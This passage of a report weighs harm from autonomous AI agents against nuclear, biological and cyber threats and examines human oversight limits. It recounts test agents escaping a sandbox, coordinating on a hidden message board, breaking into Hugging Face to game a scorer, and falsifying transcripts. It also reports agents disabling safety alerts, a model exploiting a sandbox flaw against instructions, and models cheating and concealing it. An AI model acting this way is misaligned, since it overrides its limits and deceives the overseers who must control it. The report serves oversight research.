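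Another possible explanation for the small losses is that defenders noticed the attacks and stopped them. If Hassabis is right, damage should grow with each generation of models, whereas if defence explains the small losses, damage could stay low as long as defenders keep up. One year of incidents isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Amodei warned about a swarm of agents taking over much of the internet. According to Rai, he said such a botnet could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times puts the damage only at "billions", which could be a hundred times less, and neither account gives a calculation.

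The world economy produces a little over $300 billion of goods and services a day, so a botnet that cut world output by 5% for three weeks would cost roughly $300 billion, or 30 times as much as NotPetya. That is a plausible cost for a disruption of most of the internet. It is less clear whether agents could cause one, and some of the experts in the Los Angeles Times article consider it far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. Amodei gave his warning in September 2026 with a timeframe of 6 to 12 months, so people can check it by September 2027.

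The Federation of American Scientists compares a rapid loss of control to NotPetya and COVID-19, which both copied themselves, escaped human control and exploited weaknesses in existing systems. COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion of economic damage, a thousand times as much as NotPetya. Amodei's figure lies between the two. The Federation adds that a true rogue AI might do vastly more harm than either. That is conjecture, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because such an AI could plan, unlike a computer worm or a virus.

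The botnet conjecture includes no estimate of deaths. To kill people, agents would have to damage something that people need to stay alive. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC News that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm to attack hospitals. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the media give existential risk more attention than its likelihood justifies.

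*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* describes a more direct route to deaths. States want cyber weapons that threaten electricity, fuel and water because such threats put pressure on an enemy. They may also want an agent that would retaliate by itself if an attack killed their leaders. If people lost control of such an agent, it would already have the skills and the targets to do great harm. No public evidence shows that any state has deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent. In 2025, the paper rated AI weakest at the last stage of an attack, which is deciding what to do once inside a network.

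### RAND's study of human extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests the claim that AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They asked only whether an AI system could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

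The team examined three pathways:

| Pathway | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | There are too few warheads to reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
| Engineered pathogens | Neither shown to be likely nor ruled out | Isolated communities would survive unless something sought them out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet with very potent industrial gases | A true extinction threat, but with an unclear role for AI | Someone would have to make the gases on a huge scale without others noticing |

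Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction by any pathway. It would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved (such as chemical plants), persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintain it were dead. The team concluded that an attempt would fail without all four. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

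People have a large role in every scenario. Leaders might launch nuclear weapons because they believed false signals from an AI system. Producing and spreading a pathogen would take human helpers or generally capable robots. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a pandemic that killed most people would probably also shut down the AI system that caused it, because people keep the power stations and data centres running.

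The RAND study is much less useful for ranking AI against other threats, because extinction is such a high bar. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so it would not meet RAND's standard.

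Vermeer considers nuclear war a more tangible concern than AI doom, but his study can't support that ranking because it finds that a full nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction either. The RAND researchers add that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next and that an attacker could combine methods, so the ability to survive each disaster separately is less reassuring than it sounds.

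Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI system wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and a country of 9 million surrendered, roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The general point is right, since conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. But the ratio is a weak guide to how many deaths a takeover would require, because German forces had already invaded the Netherlands, and Britain lost more than 40,000 civilians to bombing over the following year without surrendering. The Observatory also argues that a system could hire people for physical work instead of waiting for better robots. This weakens one of the obstacles RAND identifies in the early stages, but the system couldn't kill everyone while it still depended on human workers.

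### The part that AI adds

For the older threats, AI mostly changes how likely a disaster is. The size of a nuclear war depends on the number and power of the warheads, whether or not AI helped to start it. The Federation of American Scientists judges that AI currently lowers barriers and speeds up steps that attackers already take, rather than creating entirely new kinds of harm.

The Federation doubts that AI will soon help non-state groups build advanced nuclear weapons. It worries more about mistakes under time pressure. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to believe it. An AI system could produce a similar false alarm while giving officers less time to doubt it and no way to inspect its reasoning. Nobody has a good way to quantify this risk.

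In a randomised biology trial, 153 novices attempted a linked series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, a difference of one success.

The trial is good evidence that these models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but the models may still have made a difference. There were so few successes that a standard calculation finds the result compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or nearly tripling it. The trial tested only novices, so it is weak evidence about trained biologists, who might get more out of a model because they can already do the manual work. Developers have also released much stronger models since. People did every task by hand, so the trial measured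 help with misuse and didn't test whether an agent could get the same work done by hiring a laboratory.

AI's contribution is easier to see in cyberattacks. The Straits Times reports that the person who used AI tools against Mexican government agencies compromised some 400 million records. A Chinese-speaking group used swarms of agents against about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen unknown flaws in network equipment within a month. Skilled people could have carried out these attacks without AI, but they would probably have needed more staff and time. Both cases are misuse because people chose the targets.

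The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs.

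The increase is more than fourfold, but a model could score higher either because it strayed more often or because it succeeded more often when it strayed, and the two call for different remedies. A simulation also can't show how much damage the attack would do in a real network. Even so, the result is better evidence about autonomy risk than a count of stolen records would be, because it concerns harm that nobody asked for.

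### Whether people could undo the harm

People have had decades or longer to develop defences against the older threats. Nuclear-armed states deter one another by threatening to retaliate, vaccines limit epidemics, and software patches close the flaws attackers use. These defences mainly prevent disasters or keep them from growing, though deterrence offers no protection once it has failed.

Deterrence is poorly suited to AI agents. The Federation of American Scientists points out that it requires an opponent that others can identify, reassure, bargain with and hold to account. It may be impossible to do any of these things with an agent that has escaped human control. Governments could still deter the companies and states that build agents, for example by making them pay for the damage, but only if investigators can trace an agent to its source. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants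 played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution emerged as a key need. If officials mistook a software failure for an attack by another state, the mistake could lead to war.

Patches have two rough equivalents for AI agents. Developers can retrain or withdraw a faulty model, but that doesn't fix copies that someone has stolen or downloaded. Defenders can also repair the flaws an agent would exploit, and AI can help find them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber found unknown flaws in the engine of Google's Chrome browser, which Google then fixed. But a capable agent blocked by one patch would look for another way in.

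Recovery from NotPetya depended partly on luck. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 article in *Wired*, the shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network from a single surviving copy of crucial data, in an office in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Offline copies would help against agents too, because no agent can alter a disk that isn't connected to anything. But restoring data wouldn't remove an agent that was still running elsewhere.

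For an agent that had already spread worldwide, Vermeer explored three options in a RAND paper of November 2025:

- A nuclear explosion high above the Earth, whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics.
- A shutdown of the global internet.
- A specialised AI tool that would hunt the rogue system.

Each of these countermeasures might not work and could do great damage. The electromagnetic pulse would require detonating a nuclear weapon. An internet shutdown that cut world output by a fifth would cost over $300 billion in five days, about as much as the damage Amodei fears from a botnet. A government might therefore hesitate, which would give the agent more time to spread. A tool that hunts down the agent would do less damage if it worked, but its makers would have to be sure they could control it.

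Vermeer looked only at measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. Smaller measures might be enough if people acted early. Cutting the power to one data centre causes little disruption, as does isolating one infected traveller. Preparation could also make early action more likely, and *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter for emergency planners. Governments could track advanced AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear weapons, so they would at least know where a large system might be running.

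People therefore have workable remedies for an agent in one company's computers and only desperate ones for an agent that is everywhere.

### Which comparisons the evidence allows

Disease has caused the most recorded harm, followed by nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous agents. Cyberattacks rank third by financial losses, but they have killed far fewer people than disease or nuclear weapons. Recorded harm is the best evidence available, but the record covers centuries of epidemics and only a few years of capable agents.

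The future harm from agents can also be compared with that from cyber threats, because both act through the same networks and most of the damage is financial. The botnet that Amodei describes would be far worse than any cyberattack on record, but a hostile state could run the same botnet on purpose, so its severity doesn't show that agents are worse than hackers. An uncontrolled agent would at most be harder to bargain with and switch off.

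Comparing the worst harm agents could do with that of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is much less certain. The famine estimate comes from a model, while the claim that agents could kill billions assumes that they gain access to nuclear or biological weapons or take control permanently. The case for ranking agents with the worst threats depends largely on accepting at least one of those assumptions, and no measurement of today's agents settles whether either is correct.

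The lack of deaths from AI agents so far doesn't settle how much harm they could do. In July 1945 nuclear weapons had not yet killed anyone in war, but physicists had a fair idea of what one would do to a city because they could calculate the force of the explosion and had just tested a bomb in the desert. Researchers can measure how often an AI agent breaks into a simulated network, but they have no way to calculate from that how many people an agent could kill.

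## Whether people can oversee agents at every phase

How much harm an agent does depends partly on how soon someone stops it. Those who rank the risk from agents below nuclear, biological and cyber threats expect people to stop a harmful agent in time at some phase, from training to review. This requires people to see the harmful behaviour, understand it while they can still act, and be able to stop it.

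### How much a person can check

Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents and each takes one action a minute, such as opening a file or sending a message. Together they take 72,000 actions an hour. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each action can check 120 an hour, so checking them all takes 600 people.

Checking 1% of the actions takes only six people, but safety then depends on choosing the right 1%. Suppose 10 of the 72,000 actions are dangerous. If the six people choose 720 actions at random, they have only about a 10% chance of reading at least one of the dangerous ones. If they use software that picks out suspicious actions and catches 80% of the dangerous ones, they will read about eight, and the other two will go through unread.

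Even 30 seconds per action is optimistic, because an action that looks harmless alone can be part of an attack. Investigators at Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the July 2026 break-in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. At 30 seconds each, one person would need nearly four working weeks to read them, and would then have to work out how they fitted together.

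AI companies already struggle with oversight. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that employees sometimes can't keep up with the volume of data from its model tests. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that in late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If each incident took one hour to investigate, 20,000 of them would occupy ten people full-time for about a year.

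Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, described such logs as "too much for any one human to handle" in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*. He suggests having language models read the logs continuously for signs of a threat. Something like this is probably unavoidable, but it means human overseers judge another system's account of the actions instead of reading the actions themselves. The software also has to work at scale. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that being able to detect a problem in one agent's record is different from raising an alert across millions.

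### Attention and automation bias

Psychologists have studied monitoring since the Second World War, when radar operators were missing submarines on their screens. Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a clock face in small steps for two hours and report the rare times it jumped twice as far. He reported in 1948 that they missed about one in six of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than one in four after that.

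People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a study published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task designed to resemble searching luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

The six reviewers in the invented example have a similar task, since about eight of the 720 actions they review are dangerous. If they also miss 30%, they will find between five and six of the original 10 dangerous actions. That is a poor result if each dangerous action does separate damage. But it is a good result if a single find leads someone to stop the whole run, because the chance of missing all eight is less than one in 10,000, provided the misses are independent. So checking a small sample can work when the software chooses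 the sample well and staff stop the run after one find.

A further problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests without checking it properly. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. Half the students had an automated aid that flagged events. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that their instruments were always right. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the events that the researchers had made the aid miss, while students with it noticed 59%. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

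Expertise makes people less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but experts still often do. In a 2023 study in *Radiology* by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

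A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found a smaller effect across studies of clinical software. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. This comparison is more useful for judging whether to use such software than the one Dratsch and colleagues made between good and bad advice.

Most of these experiments were short, and the volunteers had little to lose. None of the experiments involved security engineers reading the records of AI agents, so the exact percentages may not apply to that work. But the direction of the effect is consistent, and trained professionals show it too.

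Removing the software wouldn't help a company that can't hire 600 reviewers. A better remedy may be to plant harmless imitation attacks in the logs that its reviewers read. Airports do something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into luggage scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how much they miss.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the activity came from agents running on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

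In its technical report, OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another during training, then reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
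| 4–7 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Staff took it offline, fixed the flaws they knew of and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 13–19 July | Worked their way into OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th; the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
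| 19–21 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, trace the attack to its own agents and disclose it |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that should have had no contact with one another. About 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 700 then joined the attack. The agents also divided up the work. While one agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

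Impossible tasks seem to have led to the attack. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions online. METR and Redwood think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. On either account, the agents wanted a better score, but they gained nothing because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to evade.

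The agents were active outside their limits for 11 days, from 8 July until the alert on 19 July. Their intrusion into Hugging Face took about two and a half days. They got from one of its servers to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

#### Seeing, understanding and stopping

OpenAI could have seen the attack coming by reading the agents' written reasoning, which was often frank. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that called the activity unethical and refused to take part. Another agent hesitated because the attack might harm a real company's systems, but proceeded after a fellow agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline. A human supervisor would normally give or refuse that approval, but no person was watching. OpenAI had software that reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff, but it did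 not run on these tests.

Testing was therefore the phase with the least oversight, but people missed chances in other phases too. OpenAI later found that prying into systems beyond the assigned task became more common during the research model's training, and that the training rewarded some of it. Staff also saw warning signs, but the company missed them or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team knew about the agents' messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the failed service in early July didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered.

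Understanding the attack took much longer than carrying it out. Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, mostly to study a single week of activity. They had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable". Their analysis is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had invited them, and they acknowledge that not wanting to deter other companies from inviting outsiders influenced how they handled the drafting and redactions.

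Stopping the agents took several days as well. OpenAI began halting the tests soon after the alert and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. All this took place on computers that OpenAI managed, where agents are easiest to stop.

#### The damage

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code collections and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was test material in five datasets, as Shivam recounts in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*. The agents also used accounts and computers belonging to customers of at least two other companies. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

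Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that it could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. The agents were looking for test material, so they mostly stayed in systems where they might find some. This narrow aim limited the damage at least as much as human oversight did, since OpenAI detected nothing until the intrusion was over.

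### Other incidents, and when the public heard of them

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. Software that one of the models published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Meta also disclosed an incident, and ABC News reports that in both companies' cases someone had already given the models internet access, on purpose or by mistake. Those models had no sandbox to escape from, so the cases are better evidence of how people set up tests than of agents' ability to get past barriers.

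*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). At that rate, someone who read 12 complete runs chosen at random would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one such action. Random checks are therefore a reasonable way to find out that a model tends to overstep, but a bad way to catch one particular dangerous action.

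Standard safety tests may not reliably identify such models before anyone uses them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared how four agent-safety tests ranked 12 models, using a statistic that is 1 when the tests agree completely and close to 0 when they don't agree. The result was 0.10, with no evidence of agreement beyond chance. The tests covered three different kinds of risk, so a model might really be good at resisting one and bad at another. Even so, a developer can't take a high score on one test as a sign of general safety. The researchers also found that existing tests focus more on outsiders who manipulate an agent than on risks that originate in the agent itself.

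Outsiders can only review the incidents they hear about. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it, and the public learned of it from Reuters in early September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI said the episode didn't amount to a security incident. The company acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software, only after others had reported it. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had just disclosed another case, in which agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

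OpenAI has since begun to publish regular reports on misaligned behaviour. The first six included a case from October 2025, almost a year earlier. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public, IBTimes UK reports. The figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and most of the cases may have been minor. No court has tested the claims. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and argues that every large developer faces the same risks, according to Inc. Russia.

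### Whether oversight failed or was missing

These incidents support two readings. The first is that oversight failed at companies that know more about AI agents than almost anyone else. OpenAI had the monitoring software, the staff and several warnings over more than six weeks. If a company like that lets a dangerous test continue, a hospital or a shop with no specialists is unlikely to do better. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get.

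On the second reading, the agents had very little oversight to evade. OpenAI had lowered the safeguards for the test, its monitors weren't running, and the damage was limited. thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, is scathing about OpenAI but agrees on this point, describing "a total lack of oversight" and arguing that the company didn't look. In OpenAI's later tests, giving agents the instructions and software set-up that ChatGPT normally uses reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100 in some trials, which suggests that the ordinary protections matter.

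If a hundredfold reduction carried over directly, there would have been seven attackers instead of 700. Seven agents among tens of thousands might never have found one another. But they might also have been enough to start the attack, since it grew from discoveries that a few agents made and shared with the rest.

The strongest evidence against the second reading is that some agents tried to tamper with the records people would use to check them. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, to make an action look like something else. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but METR and Redwood did not check OpenAI's claim. OpenAI also found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers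 rather than the automatic scorer. On the available evidence, oversight was mostly missing, but the agents had begun to develop ways of defeating it.

Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. That would have left plenty of time to prevent the break-in. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so they might be slower to detect something new.

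An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June OpenAI's staff received one, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. In August the company announced a rule that staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which should particularly help tired or busy reviewers.

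On 20 September, with the new system in place, an agent got onto the internet during a training run. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened, according to California's complaint. If that is right, OpenAI now detects problems much faster than it stops them. It is unclear whether this alert was severe enough for the 30-minute rule to apply.

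OpenAI eventually aims to have software shut down the most serious cases automatically. That would remove the slowest step, but people would no longer decide on each shutdown. Staff would still choose what triggers a shutdown and when to restart, so their control would move from individual actions to the rules. Companies that let software approve agents' ordinary actions are making a similar change.

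Even if oversight was mostly missing in July, safeguards will be lowered again, because developers have to test dangerous abilities with some protections off to learn what a model can do. The most capable agents will therefore often have the fewest restraints during testing. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that such tests belong on computers with no internet connection. That barrier would depend much less on people paying attention, though it would make some tests slower and less realistic.

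### The same limits in nuclear, biological and cyber safeguards

People have failed at other safeguards too. In August 2007, crews at an air force base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours because one team after another had skipped or botched its checks. They relied on each other to be careful, and made the same kind of error as the students who relied on an automated aid.

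Overseeing agents differs from overseeing nuclear weapons in how much people have to watch. A country has a limited number of warheads, which stay where they are unless someone moves them, and US rules require at least two authorised people to be present when anyone has access to one. A base can assign several people to a single missile, but no company could do the same for each of 72,000 agent actions an hour.

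Nuclear inspectors also have more time. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect missing weapon-ready plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and missing natural or low-enriched uranium within a year. These intervals roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into a bomb. By the same principle, people would have had to intervene within three days to prevent the July agents' break-in, and within hours to contain it once it began, so a weekly meeting to review incidents would be too slow.

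Biological safeguards are slower but can miss failures just as easily. For about a decade, a US Army laboratory at Dugway in Utah sent live anthrax to other laboratories that expected dead spores, because its tests to confirm that the spores were dead weren't good enough. A company that received a sample noticed the problem in 2015. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Like OpenAI, the laboratory learned of its failure with outside help, but it had more opportunity to recover because a sealed tube of anthrax doesn't spread through a network while people investigate.

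Cyber safeguards are the most similar to those for agents, since defenders in both cases have to monitor large amounts of data. The security company Mandiant found that intruders remained undetected for a median of 11 days in 2024. OpenAI also took 11 days to notice its agents' activity, so it wasn't unusually slow compared with ordinary break-ins. But according to The Decoder, Bloomberg reported that the agents did in hours what would have taken a skilled human hacker weeks. Agents can therefore do more than human intruders before they are detected, even when detection takes the same time.

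Unlike warheads and pathogens, agents can also interfere with the people and systems that monitor them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts in a system for flagging misbehaving models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that the incident affected nobody outside the company, which said it didn't "yet have a satisfying explanation". Human hackers disable alarms too, so security teams keep a copy of the logs on a machine that an intruder can't reach. AI companies can likewise keep copies of logs where their own agents can't reach them.

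## Whether a good record justifies more autonomy

No company can check everything its agents do, so people also judge an agent by its past behaviour. Gradual trust-building turns this habit into a policy. The policy relies on predicting future behaviour from past behaviour, and simple statistics show how far a record can support such predictions.

### What a clean record proves

An agent can complete 10,000 tasks without a serious failure and still have a failure rate above zero. An agent that fails seriously once in every 20,000 tasks, on average, would have the same clean record about 61% of the time.

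The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. If an agent fails on a share *p* of its tasks, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound, meaning an agent with any higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such trials. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule in 1983 to doctors, who face the same problem when nobody in a small drug trial has a side effect.

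For 10,000 clean tasks the bound is 0.03%. A programmer who gives the agent 20 tasks a day could then expect at most one failure every five or six months. But a popular agent might do a million tasks a day for all its customers together:

| Clean tasks so far | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 a day |
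| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3 a day |
| 100 million | 0.000003% | 11 a year |

After a period of any length without failures, the record can't rule out an average of three failures in the next period of the same length, though the true rate may be much lower. One year without failures is therefore not enough to rule out a failure in the following year.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, that the same system does all of them under the same conditions, and that someone would have noticed a failure.

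The bound assumes that tasks are independent, which is doubtful for software. If the 10,000 tasks were really variations on 100 situations, the record is closer to 100 tasks without a failure, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 3%. Failures can also cluster, as they did when a few agents' discoveries drew hundreds of others into the Hugging Face break-in. An average of 300 failures a day could mean 99 days with no failures and 30,000 on the hundredth.

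People may also miss failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal through unintended or unauthorised means, and every model it tested tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. If people notice only one failure in ten, 10,000 apparently clean tasks give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. At a million tasks a day, that allows 3,000 failures a day instead of 300.

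### When the agent gets more access

Building trust in an agent gradually means deliberately changing the conditions it works under. An agent that could only propose changes may have a clean record partly because it had no opportunity to do damage.

AISI ran into this problem when it compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. It turned on live internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, AISI told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause of the unauthorised actions that followed. Nobody could have predicted those actions from a clean record on a sealed network, because agents there couldn't reach real systems.

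The wording of instructions can matter as much as access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation in which AISI gave Astra hard cybersecurity problems and left internet access on, apparently by accident. Astra attacked software outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out using it more explicitly. The drop is encouraging, but a developer that builds a record using carefully written instructions will learn little about how its agent behaves when customers write less careful ones.

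Longer tasks also change the conditions an agent works under. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was trying out a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one case, it was working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, which the company uses for messaging, but the contest's instructions asked for them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then used it to post the results on GitHub. A good record on ten-minute tasks, even a thousand of them, would probably not have revealed this tendency.

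### When the model changes

Developers replace their models every few months, and a new version can behave very differently under the same name and in the same product. In the AISI simulations, GPT-5.5 never completed an unrequested attack, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

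If a company had watched GPT-5.5 complete 100 such runs without an attack, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3% on the model's attack rate. The next version's attack rate would have been twice that bound, and the rate of the version after it almost ten times.

A change of model can also improve safety. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was safer than Sol. One test gave the models extremely hard hacking problems along with a tempting target they weren't supposed to touch. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Among Anthropic's models, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't appear to have this problem.

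OpenAI's results and AISI's can both be right, because they concern different situations. Astra improved most on tests that resembled the Hugging Face incident. For example, Sol followed improper instructions on a message board in 52% of cases, and Astra never did. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in simulation, serious misbehaviour fell by only about half, from 73 cases to 34. Astra may have learned to respect limits in general, or mainly to avoid the kinds of failure OpenAI had just studied. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match the tempting-target test, which supports the first explanation, but AISI's 29.2% figure fits the second better.

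A clean record can also come from a lack of skill. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take it over every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and the network had no security staff, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company. Still, if a weaker model has stayed out of such networks, people can't assume it did so because it was well behaved. A more capable successor with the same inclinations could do much more harm.

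### When a model can tell it is being tested

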